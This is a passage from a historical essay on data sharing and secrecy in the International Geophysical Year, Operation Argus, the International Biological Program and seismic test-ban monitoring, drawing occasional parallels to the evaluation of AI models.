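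The Soviet Union had less to conceal than Wyckoff supposed. Khrushchev had not yet approved a scientific satellite, and the scientists who would plan its instruments had barely begun to meet. They also worked outside the Soviet IGY committee, which for more than a year showed little interest in taking part in the project. At Barcelona in September 1956, Bardin announced that the Soviet Union planned an IGY satellite, but he gave no details.

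In June 1957 Belousov brought an outline of the Soviet rocket and satellite programme to Brussels. Richard Porter, who chaired the American satellite panel, noted on his copy twelve points that the Americans had disclosed and the Soviets had left out, including launch sites, tracking systems and instruments. The Soviets also kept upcoming launch dates secret. According to James, their scientists said they wanted to avoid "boasting". Secrecy also hid their launch failures, whereas American failures were shown on television. The satellite's carrier was an intercontinental missile, so details of the launch would also have revealed details of the weapon.

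The Soviets did publish details of the planned signals and the equipment for receiving them, in the magazine *Radio* and the newspaper *Soviet Patriot* between June and August 1957, so that Soviet radio amateurs could help with tracking. Western specialists on the Soviet Union missed the articles. Bardin also sent the two tracking frequencies to Washington, about six weeks before an IGY conference on rockets and satellites opened there on 30 September. For unknown reasons, his letter never reached the American panel that urgently needed it. Sputnik 1 went up on 4 October, as the conference was ending, and Western scientists had to adapt their receivers in a hurry.

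The open release left out the rocket, the launch site and the date. Releasing only part of the information was a sensible compromise between secrecy and cooperation, but it partly failed because the recipients did not recognize the significance of what they had received.

A harder dispute was over whether, and how soon, stations that recorded a foreign satellite's signals should send the original, unprocessed recordings to the satellite's owner. A satellite passes over many countries, and any station below it with the right equipment can record its transmissions. The country that built it is usually best placed to interpret them, because it knows which instrument produced which signal. The question mattered more to the Soviet Union, which had less access to stations abroad, particularly in the southern hemisphere. Scientific credit was also at stake. Van Allen's group discovered the belts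 of radiation around the Earth in early 1958, and he later took care to say that he had not got ahead of his Soviet rivals through better access to foreign recordings.

Day went to Moscow in January 1958 to negotiate the satellite rules for the Guide. The Soviets discussed their revisions with him, then sent a further version and said it was the one "we shall stick to". Day accepted what he called "the two programme principle", under which the two sides agreed to differ. Another working group tried at the Moscow assembly that summer, but its American chairman, Homer Newell, reported that it had still not reached complete agreement. The text that CSAGI published in 1959 reflected the remaining disagreement.

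In 1960 Center B issued a tally of everything it had sent and received. Its official responsibilities included rockets and satellites, but it listed no data sent or received for either. The distinction between basic data and finished products had not made these data easier to share, because each side wanted the other's raw recordings, and the satellite's owner could supply the context that made them valuable.

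### The secret explosions of Operation Argus

The United States kept a much larger secret, Operation Argus. In late August and early September 1958, during the IGY, a Navy task force of nine ships and about 4,500 men launched three missiles from the South Atlantic, each carrying a small nuclear warhead that exploded high above the Earth. A history by the Defense Nuclear Agency describes the operation as the only clandestine test series in seventeen years of American atmospheric testing. Most of the military personnel who took part did not know its true purpose.

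Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had proposed the experiment. A nuclear explosion releases electrons. Near the ground they lose their energy within a few metres, but several hundred miles up there is almost no air to stop them. There, the Earth's magnetic field makes them spiral along its lines. As they approach a pole the field grows stronger, the spiral tightens, and they turn back towards the other pole. A typical electron that turned back 185 miles above New York would reach the southern hemisphere and return about ten times a second. The electrons also drift eastward, so within a few hours they form a shell around the planet.

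The Pentagon wanted to know whether a larger explosion of this kind could disrupt radio and radar or damage the fuses of incoming missiles. It hurried because a halt to nuclear testing seemed likely that autumn, and the task force carried out the operation within five months of its conception.

If the effect worked, it would be worldwide, and any nation with instruments in the right places could record it. The planners treated the readings as open because they could not stop the Soviet Union, or the IGY's own observers, from taking measurements. They could only prevent others from understanding the results, so they kept secret the timing and purpose of the tests, which they called the context.

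The best readings came from an American satellite, Explorer IV. EARTH Magazine's *Operation Argus creates first anthropogenic space weather* recounts that Van Allen fitted it out in May 1958 to monitor the explosions and that it went into orbit in July. Explorer IV was also part of the IGY, which created a problem for the Pentagon. After what a reporter called a "long battle", the United States had gotten a firm commitment to publish such data into the satellite section of the Guide. Under that commitment, the measurements Explorer IV had radioed down were due for release in September 1959.

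The reporter made this point in a February 1959 letter to James Killian, the president's science adviser (The New York Times, 1959). The *Times* had learned of Argus before the tests. After it asked Porter about the plans, the Pentagon's research agency urgently asked it to stay silent and promised that it could publish first. Only the reporter and the paper's military editor, Hanson Baldwin, were supposed to know.

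The reporter argued that too many pieces were already public by the time of the letter. Christofilos had published a paper on the effect that described injecting electrons from a satellite but didn't mention the bomb. Van Allen had told a scientific meeting in December that Explorer IV detected a tripling of radiation after other, larger American explosions over the Pacific. A government radio-warning service had reported a magnetic disturbance on 3–4 September that it could not easily link to any solar event. Science writers at the December meeting had begun asking the right questions.

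The *Times* had consulted six scientists who knew the project and its military implications. All six thought that an account without the exact height, location and size of the explosions would reveal nothing not already known. Officials objected on diplomatic grounds. They also feared that a partial disclosure would lead to a complete one and draw the attention of people abroad who had not yet thought much about the effect.

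Later that month Van Allen sent Killian his own secret memorandum, published in *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)* (Wellerstein, 2012). Van Allen thought secrecy no longer had much practical use, since scientists without clearances were already discussing the idea. He believed a full report would raise American prestige. If the United States waited, the Soviet Union might perform the same experiment openly, take the credit, and leave the United States "Sputniked" again. He called Argus the greatest geophysical experiment ever conducted.

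The Defense Department was already preparing a release when the *Times* called to say it was about to publish Baldwin's report. Officials then cleared as much material as they could to coincide with the story, and the government acknowledged the tests on 19 March 1959.

It is hard to say how much the IGY rule contributed. The leak explains the exact date of disclosure, and Van Allen's case rested on prestige and on the weakness of the secret. But the rule set a deadline. An official who wanted to keep Argus secret beyond September would have had to withhold data that the United States had insisted on making public, and explain why. This gave supporters of disclosure an argument that did not depend on anyone's goodwill.

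Argus also harmed the IGY in a way that withholding a few readings would not have. Geophysicists around the world were trying to measure natural disturbances, and one participant had secretly added artificial ones. The explosions may or may not have contributed to the disturbance of 3–4 September, but the researchers who puzzled over it could not consider them as a cause. For half a year, scientists using the shared archives lacked information they needed to interpret accurate readings.

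### Gravity and the shape of the Earth

The IGY also studied gravity, which mattered a great deal to missile designers. A missile's instruments cannot measure gravity directly, so the guidance system has to calculate it from a model prepared before launch, and any error in that model shifts where the missile lands. Designers also needed the exact distance and direction between two continents, which old national maps could not provide because each country had measured from its own starting point.

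Geodesy, the science of the Earth's shape and gravity field, therefore became partly secret. From about 1950 to 1970 the world's leading geodesy group worked at Ohio State University, funded almost entirely by military and intelligence agencies. *Crossing Olentangy River* (Cloud, 2000) describes how the group found elaborate ways to do in isolation what geodesists had always done with colleagues abroad, and how its members learned both to distribute their results and to disguise them. The secrecy around research that used gravity readings is well established and fits the IGY's own distinction between basic data and finished products. It is less clear how many individual readings the armed services kept out of the exchange.

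Elsewhere in military mapping, by contrast, finished maps could be shared while the original images stayed secret. In *American Cartographic Transformations during the Cold War*, Cloud explains that the main purpose of classifying a system is to protect the technology and what it can do. The data need to be secret only so far as they reveal the system. The agencies that collected images from aircraft and, later, satellites worked under increasingly strict secrecy, while those that turned the information into maps worked largely in the open. The maps were safe to share because users could not tell from them how the information had been obtained.

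Cloud gives an example of how scientists worked under such rules. In 1953 Paige Truesdell, of a Navy centre for interpreting photographs, had to report to a professional society on unclassified military studies of terrain. He said that, as far as his section knew, there were none. He then described several "associated projects" that he was free to discuss, including the study of Antarctic surface features and the use of infrared photographs to find diseased crops. Often the people who did this work had also done the secret studies, using the same equipment and data.

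### The ocean floor

Soviet ships were making oceanographic observations both for the IGY and, as "internal observations", for the current Five-Year Plan. On 10 March 1958, eighteen men from powerful Soviet organisations met in Moscow to discuss whether foreigners would be able to obtain everything that went into Center B. They saw the value of keeping all the data together, so they decided to store both kinds at the center, handle them separately and send only the IGY data abroad.

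This kept the promise as written. The IGY had never claimed a right to everything its members measured, and a government that must open its whole archive may well prefer not to join. The weakness is that the government decides which data to label as IGY data. A foreign scientist could check whether the promised IGY readings had arrived, but he could not see what else the ships had recorded or whether the most interesting measurements had been labeled internal.

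The US Navy classified detailed contour maps of the sea floor, which submarines could use to navigate and hide. Ships measure the sea's depth by sending a pulse of sound to the bottom and timing the echo. Each measurement is called a sounding, and with enough of them a cartographer can draw a contour map showing the depth at any point.

In 1957 Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp, who were mapping the Atlantic floor at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, published a physiographic diagram of the North Atlantic. It was a drawing of the sea floor as it might look from above and to one side if the water were drained. Tharp later recalled that the Navy's restriction was one reason they chose this form. They worked from depth profiles along ships' tracks and sketched in the relief between the tracks from what they knew of similar terrain. A reader could follow a mountain range or find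 the edge of a plain, but could not read off exact depths.

For geologists the loss was limited, because the shape of the seafloor mattered more than the exact depths. The diagrams showed the long mid-ocean ridges to people who had never seen a sounding. By November 1960, as James notes, *Life* magazine was printing a map that showed the ridges clearly, and they later became part of the evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. Heezen and Tharp could publish the diagrams more easily than the soundings behind them, because a submarine captain could use the exact depths. This was the reverse of the IGY's general rule, under which the soundings would have been harmless basic data and the interpreted picture would have needed protection.

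## The institutions it left, and the attempt to repeat it in biology

The IGY's observers were due to stop on 31 December 1958, but some had barely started. According to Bulkeley, a Soviet tractor train did not reach the point in Antarctica farthest from the sea until 14 December, and its crew ran a station there for twelve days.

The Soviet committee therefore wanted more time, while the American committee had promised Congress that the IGY would end. Their compromise, a further year under two different names, depended on loose wording at the Moscow assembly. Krigyan (1959), in *Fifth Assembly of the Special Committee of the International Geophysical Year*, reports that CSAGI adopted the Soviet proposal as a recommendation that countries keep observing through 1959 under CSAGI's leadership, at the same level and in the fields their national committees had outlined. This let the Americans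 tell Congress that the IGY was over and let the Soviets keep the name, which Korsmo writes they needed to continue their projects and their exchanges with foreigners. Any country could stop, and only a limited group went on, according to IISL's *International Geophysical Year (IGY) report*.

The delegates also recommended making the World Data Centers permanent, and noted that geophysicists would need a lasting way to coordinate their work after CSAGI ended. Berkner, who had tried three years earlier to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica, had resigned as CSAGI's vice-president, and Belousov, of the Soviet Union, replaced him.

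### Committees for Antarctica, the oceans and space

ICSU, the scientific unions' parent body, met part of this need with three standing committees: the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), the Scientific Committee on Oceanic Research (SCOR) and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR). Korsmo says all three emerged from the IGY, but it played a larger part in the origins of some than of others.

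Of the institutions the IGY left, SCAR owes it the most. ICSU approved the committee in September 1957 and invited the twelve countries then working in Antarctica, which had most of their stations there because of the IGY. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Around the world in 365 days* names SCAR and the Antarctic Treaty as the IGY's two most important consequences. Antarctic research soon spread beyond geophysics. *Big Science and Big Data in Biology* (Aronova, Baker and Oreskes, 2010) reports that the United States started six long-term biological programmes in Antarctica in the summer of 1958–59, and that a year later biologists and geologists outnumbered all other specialists on the American teams.

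ICSU already had a joint committee on oceanography by 1954, so the IGY probably hastened SCOR more than it caused it. COSPAR existed because there were satellites, and those came from missile programmes. The Soviet rocket engineer Sergei Korolyov would have wanted a satellite anyway, but the American plan to launch one during the IGY gave him a deadline. In August 1955 he was offering his government a chance to beat the Americans by launching just before the IGY began.

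### What became of the data centers

The number of World Data Centers grew after 1958. There were 27 at first, counting each subject archive separately, according to EOmag. *The Electronic Geophysical Year (eGY) and the World Data Center System* (Clark, Minster and Kihn, 2008) reports more than 51 in twelve countries fifty years later. In 2008 ICSU decided to replace them with the World Data System, which still links archives around the world.

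The second Polar Year already had a world data centre. The IGY added the practice of keeping matching copies in rival countries, but routine copying continued only in a few subjects where it was well established and cheap. The International Council for Science explains that the archives from spacecraft became too large to duplicate and that the cost was far beyond the centres' budgets.

The American archives also became more national. The armed services wanted processed data faster than the World Data Centers could supply it, so they set up their own centres. In 1961 the oceanographic archive at Texas A&M College merged with a Navy one. Foreign researchers could generally still get the data, but Aronova and colleagues think the archives stopped being a symbol of international science.

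### The carbon dioxide record

Korsmo also counts the monitoring of atmospheric carbon dioxide among the IGY's legacies. Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began continuous measurements on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in March 1958. The IGY gave him money and sites far from cities and forests that would disturb the readings. The idea was already his, as he had been measuring the gas in air samples for several years.

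Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon dioxide in summer and release it in winter, so the level at Mauna Loa rises and falls every year. The IGY lasted eighteen months, which is long enough to see this cycle but too short to establish a trend. The record became famous because other funders kept paying for it, though budget cuts stopped the Hawaiian measurements for part of spring 1964. A campaign can do little more than start the series of measurements needed to find a rate of change.

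### The Antarctic Treaty

The twelve governments that had worked in Antarctica during the IGY signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, eleven months after the IGY ended. The treaty is often cited as proof that scientific cooperation leads to political agreement. *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty* (2009) calls this a "creation myth" that mixes an important truth with a good deal of misinformation. Many non-scientists had argued for international control of the continent, the first as early as 1910.

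Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway each claimed part of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine soldiers fired warning shots at a British party, and Britain responded by landing marines. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. The US Navy planned an expedition for 1949 to "explore, occupy, and develop" the continent and strengthen the American position, but it never sailed.

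Diplomats were trying to settle the dispute over territorial claims in Antarctica long before the IGY. In 1948 the United States proposed some form of international administration, and Chile replied with a plan to suspend all claims for five to ten years while the parties negotiated. Neither idea won enough support. American Diplomacy's *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) traces the Eisenhower administration's policy from 1953, four years before the IGY opened. By 1957 the State Department had drafted studies of joint sovereignty and of a United Nations trusteeship, which accompany Boggs's *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles still had in mind a joint organisation to administer the continent. He expected the most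 trouble from Chile and Argentina, because of their dispute with Britain.

Article II of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) explicitly draws on the IGY, providing that freedom of research and cooperation shall continue "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". Article III commits the parties to exchange research plans, staff and results, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which is weaker than the IGY's detailed lists of data to deliver. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests but lets military personnel and equipment support research. That exception also fits IGY practice, because armed services had carried and supplied many of the scientists.

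Article IV, the clause on territorial claims, has a mixed origin. It does not require any party to give up a claim or recognise anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The Australian magazine Inside Story notes that the article adopted the compromise in Chile's 1948 proposal, the Escudero Plan. Julio Escudero, the jurist it was named after, was one of the three men who signed the treaty for Chile.

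The IGY also served as a trial run for freezing territorial claims in Antarctica. Governments had agreed to set aside their legal arguments while the scientists worked, and Argentina and Chile had stated that IGY research would give nobody territorial rights. The Soviet Union then built stations on land that Australia claimed, and Australia kept its claim. By 1959, a government with a claim could cite this experience to critics at home who called a freeze a surrender.

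The arms-control clauses owe much less to the IGY. Britain, Argentina and Chile had promised one another every year since 1949 not to send warships south of 60°S, the treaty's boundary. Argentina proposed the ban on nuclear explosions in Article V. The United States wanted to ban only explosions carried out without notice and consultation, but gave way after the Soviet Union and Chile backed Argentina. The United States had exploded three nuclear warheads above the South Atlantic during the IGY, so the IGY had set no precedent for the ban.

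Inspection was also new. IGY participants had relied on what each national committee chose to send, whereas Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets observers from any of the twelve signatories enter any station at any time and observe any part of the continent from the air. Britain and Australia pressed for inspection because they thought a promise to keep weapons out of an empty continent would mean little if nobody could check it.

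Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty turned IGY practice into a rule about who can vote. The twelve original signatories have permanent votes. A country that joins later can take part in decisions only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity", for instance by running a station. The rule encourages research, but it also protects the position of the states that happened to be in Antarctica in 1957. Leary and Jabour, in *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*, describe science as a condition that states must meet, and *An international hierarchy of science* describes it as controlling entry to an exclusive club. Of the treaty's 58 parties, 29 have a vote.

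The IGY's largest effect on the Antarctic Treaty may have been to bring the Soviet Union to Antarctica. The United States had hoped to settle the continent's future without the Soviet Union, which had said in 1950 that it would not accept such a settlement. Once Soviet scientists had stations there and meant to keep them after 1958, a treaty that excluded the Soviet Union would have been nearly useless. The approaching end of the IGY also forced governments to decide what would happen to all the stations. The American diplomat Paul Daniels consulted the other governments from 1957 to 1959, work that Reynolds (1963) singles out for praise in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*. When the treaty conference met, Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that the two superpowers were for once in thorough agreement.

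The IGY therefore largely explains which governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, when they signed and what they promised about research. Older disputes explain the rest of the treaty, which might not have existed without them. This is a reason for caution in using the IGY as a model for AI. A measurement campaign could give governments a deadline and experience of working together, but the governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty already wanted a settlement, and none of them was giving up anything it was then using.

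The treaty did not take politics out of Antarctic science either. *The Antarctic Treaty, Territorial Claims and a Continent for Science* notes that some governments still use mapping and new bases to support their positions, and a paper from the Parliament of Australia (2021) warns that some parties use research to compete.

### A biological year that became a decade

Biologists were the first to try to copy the IGY's whole format. In March 1959 Berkner discussed a biological version with ICSU's president, Rudolph Peters, and the Italian geneticist Giuseppe Montalenti, who headed the international biological union. ICSU's board first considered an International Biological Year, but soon decided that even eighteen months would be too short to collect much data. The plan became the International Biological Program (IBP), which ran from 1964 to 1974. Dozens of countries took part, according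 to Quanta Magazine's *Imagining Data Without Division* (2013). The history by Aronova and colleagues is mostly about the American part, so its conclusions may apply less well to other countries.

Biological data from the IGY had already proved hard to combine. Some IGY ships collected plankton, and in 1961 two scientists tried to assemble the results at the American oceanographic archive. Some of the ships' biologists had traced radioactive carbon, some had analysed pigments and others had estimated the total mass of living matter, so the two scientists had to leave out vast amounts of data to produce a coherent set.

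The IGY's geophysicists had agreed on common methods before they began observing, which suggests that the trouble lay in the measurements. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the IGY's biological projects came from individual scientists with separate sponsors, and nobody coordinated them worldwide as CSAGI coordinated geomagnetism. The Navy, for example, sponsored a sizeable study of dentistry in Antarctica.

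The IBP also began without a scientific question. Its first promoters suggested human heredity, plant breeding and the conservation of threatened natural communities, which were largely their own interests. Conrad Waddington, who took over the biological union in 1961, later admitted that his first impulse was "to kill the whole thing". He rescued it by choosing to study how living things turn solar energy into food and other useful matter, a subject of obvious importance to humanity. The official theme became "The Biological Basis of Productivity and Human Welfare".

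Many American biologists disliked this. The zoologist David Livingston replied that productivity mattered to them as people but was not a biological problem in the way the genetic code was. He thought the IGY had succeeded because it dealt with genuine geophysical problems and did not promise to prevent earthquakes. This was a little generous, given what the armed forces wanted from the IGY. The ecologist Lamont Cole called the IBP a "boondoggle" that was taking advantage of the IGY's success. He saw no need in it for international cooperation or simultaneous observations.

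Cole's objection challenges the reason for having a campaign. Stations had to record a magnetic storm at the same time, but ecologists did not need to observe a forest in Oregon and a grassland in Colorado on the same day. They could still learn by comparing the two over many years, without a shared schedule.

### Measuring before agreeing what to measure

Other critics objected to the very idea of standard methods. The oceanographer Gordon Riley wrote in 1964 that he did not know how to measure marine productivity meaningfully. Chemists could standardise the radioactive-carbon method, but plankton release part of what they produce into the water, where that method does not detect it. "We are not sure yet just what it is we need to measure," he wrote. The botanist Raymond Fosberg found most existing methods so unconvincing that making any of them standard would be "catastrophic". He wanted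 ecologists to keep inventing methods until one worked.

Roger Revelle, the oceanographer who led the American planning, partly agreed. He told Congress that the geophysicists had been in the "straightforward business" of making measurements, whereas the IBP would first have to find out what kind to make. He hoped to develop the methods and train the people as part of the programme. The IBP therefore had to do exploratory research and a worldwide survey at the same time.

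The most ambitious American part was a set of ecosystem studies. The planners divided the country into five regions, or biomes: tundra, grassland, desert, coniferous forest and eastern deciduous forest. At sites in each, teams would measure all the main components of the ecosystem, such as plant growth, respiration, soil and climate. Modellers would combine the measurements in a computer model of the whole ecosystem, which managers could use to predict the effects of a change. The grassland study, based at Fort Collins in Colorado, was meant to be the example for the others.

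The results were hard to combine. At an IBP assembly, the marine biologist M. Dunbar gave the example that one report might give the carbon that plankton fix under each *square* metre of sea in a day, and another the amount in each *cubic* metre in a year. A daily figure of 300 milligrams per square metre works out to 10 milligrams per cubic metre if the productive layer is 30 metres deep, but only 3 if it is 100 metres deep. To get a yearly total, a reader also has to know how production changed with the seasons. Authors often left this information out, and nobody could calculate it afterwards from the figures they gave.

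Revelle had urged the American committee to set up data centers at the start. Most project proposals mentioned them only in their closing lines, and even the grassland study did not open its data bank until late. By mid-1973 the biome programmes had 1,182 datasets containing nearly six million measurements, but the scientists who had led the work still controlled most of them. At one forest site in Oregon, a vault held punched cards of IBP data that nobody had properly documented.

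In late 1974 Battelle, a research organisation, reviewed three of the five programmes for the National Academy of Sciences. More than 95% of the researchers it contacted had given data to the modellers, but they had done so through personal contacts and had collected the data without knowing which sampling procedures or formats the modellers needed. Battelle also found that some researchers were reluctant to release data to the data banks, and that common formats were missing or ignored.

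The lack of agreed measurements therefore explains only part of the failure, and organisation mattered as well. Congress had set aside money for the American IGY programme, and the committee's panels decided how to distribute it. In the IBP, each funding agency judged proposals itself and paid the scientist directly, so the programme's committee had little power over anyone who ignored its formats. Field biologists also resented the modellers, who they said had reduced them to "clipping and weighing" grass.

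Some of them also thought the models left out the biology. Researchers can trace energy through an ecosystem by burning samples and measuring the heat released. The zoologist Dennis Crisp remarked that by this measure a juicy steak and an old leather boot are equal. Measurements can be precise, standard and comparable across the world without capturing what people care about.

AI evaluators are in a similar position. They can reliably count a model's correct answers, but they are much less sure what the count indicates about behaviour in ordinary use, or about a model that detects that it is being tested. Fosberg's objection applies to them too, because a campaign that standardised its methods today might standardise poor ones. But under his alternative, in which every laboratory invents its own method until a good one appears, nobody can compare results in the meantime, and AI developers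 will not wait for the measurements to improve.

### From the IBP to long-term research

The National Academy of Sciences released a harsh report on the American programme in January 1975. Critics said the programme had funded researchers who would not have won ordinary grants and had accumulated data without showing how ecosystems work. The large models had also failed. George Innis, a systems analyst on the grassland study, had already warned that the approach had no future in its existing form.

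The National Science Foundation still kept funding the ecosystem studies. The IBP had trained almost two thousand scientists in ecosystem science and helped to create research centres at major universities. One of the foundation's programme officers later said that the biome projects had made the field legitimate. He was not a neutral witness, since he worked for the funder, but the field lasted, and by the 1990s its approach was common in managing natural resources.

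In 1980 the foundation started the Long-Term Ecological Research (LTER) network and put a former IBP programme officer in charge. Several IBP sites were among the first to join, and the network grew from six sites to 26 by 2005. To correct what had gone wrong in the IBP, its planners made the main goal to study how each site changed over the years, instead of building a single model of a whole ecosystem. They also planned data management from the beginning, with staff trained in both ecology and statistics, and the foundation made documented, shareable data a condition of its grants.

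The planners of the Long-Term Ecological Research (LTER) network also stopped trying to settle every method in advance. Each site could choose how to study its ecosystem, while the network worked towards common measurements where they were needed to compare sites. This took years, which was possible because LTER had no closing date.

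## The seismic data tests that preceded the nuclear test ban

Seismologists, unlike the ecologists, mostly agreed on what to measure. Their readings were politically sensitive because they could show whether a government was secretly testing nuclear weapons. On 19 September 1957, in the third month of the IGY, the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground nuclear test to keep all its radioactive products in the ground, so foreign observers could not detect it by sampling the air and had to look for its seismic waves, the vibrations that an explosion or an earthquake sends through the Earth.

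At first nobody could say reliably how far away Rainier could be detected. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked it up no more than 400 km away. After an outcry from scientists, it changed the figure to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. But that record showed many signals of about the same size within 24 hours, so it was weak evidence that Rainier had been detected there.

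### Why one country's stations were not enough

To an untrained eye, underground explosions and earthquakes leave similar records. Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of a joint Soviet-American monitoring project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018), lists the features that specialists compare to distinguish them. One is the depth of the source, since nobody can bury a bomb 50 km down. The others are the mix of frequencies and the strength of the waves that pass through the Earth's interior relative to those that travel along its surface.

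These comparisons become unreliable when the signal is faint, and a government could make it fainter by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Theorists predicted that this would weaken the waves by a factor of about 200. An American experiment in Mississippi salt in 1966 weakened them by a factor of about 60, and a larger Soviet one in 1976 by about 30, so cheating was harder than the theory suggested. A cavity also muffled high frequencies less than low ones, but distant stations could miss high-frequency signals from a small explosion, so monitors wanted instruments inside the country they were watching.

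Seismologists also needed several stations to locate a tremor. Suppose the fastest waves travel at 8 km a second and a slower kind at 4.5. If the slower waves reach a station 97 seconds after the fast ones, the source is about 1,000 km away, but it could lie anywhere on a circle of that radius around the station. Two more stations in other directions give two more circles, and the source is where all three cross.

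An array, a group of linked seismometers spread over an area, can also estimate the direction a wave came from. A computer shifts the recordings in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up, then adds them together. The signal grows with the number of instruments, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number, so 25 seismometers can improve the ratio of signal to noise by up to five times.

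In 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner, the IGY's vice-president, recommended a large research programme on detecting underground nuclear tests. The programme had cost about $450 million by 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. It paid for 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. The United States later financed a large seismic array in Norway, where the rock carried signals from Soviet tests well. NORSAR, the Norwegian institution that ran the array, became a centre of test-ban research.

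Even good instruments nearby could leave monitors in doubt. On 1 August 1986, the ground shook near the Soviet test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to testing, so an explosion would have meant that it was lying. Smith reported in *Geosciences* that recordings from the surrounding region were inconclusive, but those from distant stations showed that it was an earthquake. In such a case, access to a wide network protects the suspected country as well as those monitoring it.

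### Experts without a treaty

Scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to monitor a test ban. They considered a network of 160 to 180 control posts. The network would have failed to identify about a tenth of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit those sites. The Soviets expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100. Nobody built the network, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

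Experts met occasionally until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. Sweden proposed a continuing group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The conference asked the Group to specify a monitoring system with a network of stations, a means of exchanging data, and centres to process the data. The United States, the Soviet Union and India took part in the early sessions. China did not, but its experts were attending by 1986.

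Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, credits much of its success to this arrangement. He explains in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that the link to an official conference made it easier for governments to send experts and pay for stations, but taking part did not commit anyone to negotiate a ban. The Group met for four weeks a year over twenty years and had only two chairmen. It confined itself to seismology for political reasons.

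In 1978 the Group proposed a network of more than fifty stations, which would supply data at two levels. Stations would routinely report Level I data, a few measured parameters for each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. They would send Level II data, mainly the waveform (the full recording of how the ground moved), only on request for events of particular interest.

One reason for this division was slow communications. A telex line carried about 80 bits a second, while a single seismometer that takes 40 readings a second, at 16 bits each, produces 640 bits a second. Another reason was political. Ringdal and his co-authors, who all worked at NORSAR, recall that until 1986 the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps.

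The IGY's planners had treated individual readings as safe to share and finished analyses as sensitive, but in the Group, condensed parameters were easier to share than the full waveforms behind them. Recipients who have only the parameters can't repeat the analysis to look for something the sender missed or left out, so they have to trust the sender's analyst. An AI institute puts its partners in the same position when it shares a model's scores but not the model's answers.

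The Group tried out its ideas in three worldwide technical tests, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3. The figures for GSETT-3 are from the end of the test.

| Test | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October–14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Parameters | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April–9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Parameters and sections of waveform | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
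| GSETT-3 | January 1995–early 2000 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | Arlington |

The first test mostly recorded natural earthquakes, so countries could practise the exchange without revealing much about their weapons. It showed that the Group needed to do more work on equipment and common standards. The official account, the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), is dated 31 July 1986, more than nineteen months after the test ended. AI evaluators could not wait that long, because several generations of models would have been replaced by then.

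### Private stations near the test sites

By then the Soviet position was changing. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and in July 1986 the Soviet ambassador in Geneva suggested making much greater use of waveforms. Soviet experts also returned to workshops outside Geneva after many years of staying away.

The first American seismologists to work beside the main Soviet test site came through a private agreement. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations near the site in Kazakhstan and three near the American one in Nevada. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that developed the monitoring equipment opposed such agreements with the United States. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and argued that seismologists could not monitor a test ban reliably.

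A team from three American universities set up the first Kazakh station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. The partners then built permanent stations on granite hills, with instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less noise than at the surface (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and other private donors paid most of the American costs.

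The Americans had no access to the Soviet nuclear test site itself, although the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first installation a Western station "at a Soviet nuclear test site". Their hosts gave them geological and seismic data and let them choose where to put the stations nearby. When Soviet scientists came to choose sites in Nevada that November, the State Department barred them from the state, so they had to choose from a distance.

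Amramina and Pilipenko, who drew on interviews with participants, argue that the project broke a deadlock between the governments. The project did show that American instruments could operate in Kazakhstan, and in September 1987 the partners tested the stations with three large chemical explosions. But Gorbachev also wanted to persuade Washington that he was serious about arms control, and the project gave him a way to do so. The same proposal would probably have failed a few years earlier.

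### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about the size of Soviet tests. In 1974 they had signed a treaty that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They based the accusation on how strong seismic waves from Kazakhstan were compared with those from Nevada.

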